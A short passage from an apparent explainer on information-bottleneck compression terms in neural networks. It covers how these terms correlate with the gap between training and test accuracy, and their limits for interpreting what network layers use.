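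They also measured the compression term in 562 ordinary convolutional networks, using the design of each network's remaining layers as the decoder class. The more usable irrelevant information a layer held, the larger the gap between training and test accuracy tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best of four established measures. This result is more encouraging than the inconsistent correlations that Nothnagel and Geiger found for I(X;T), perhaps because the compression term leaves out information about the label. A correlation doesn't show that compression reduces the gap, but the gap also shrank with more compression in the CIFAR-10 experiments, which changed β directly.

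When used to explain a network, this bottleneck has a problem that the original also has. If the input determines the label, a representation that contains only the label is an ideal solution, so someone explaining a prediction would still have to restrict the form of T. T may also still contain information that the chosen decoders can't extract. Xu and colleagues tested representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural networks, and found that other classes could extract more information about it. Matching the decoders to the network's remaining layers reduces this problem. But decoders trained from scratch may learn to use information that the original layers ignore, so finding out what those layers use still requires running them on the compressed activations.
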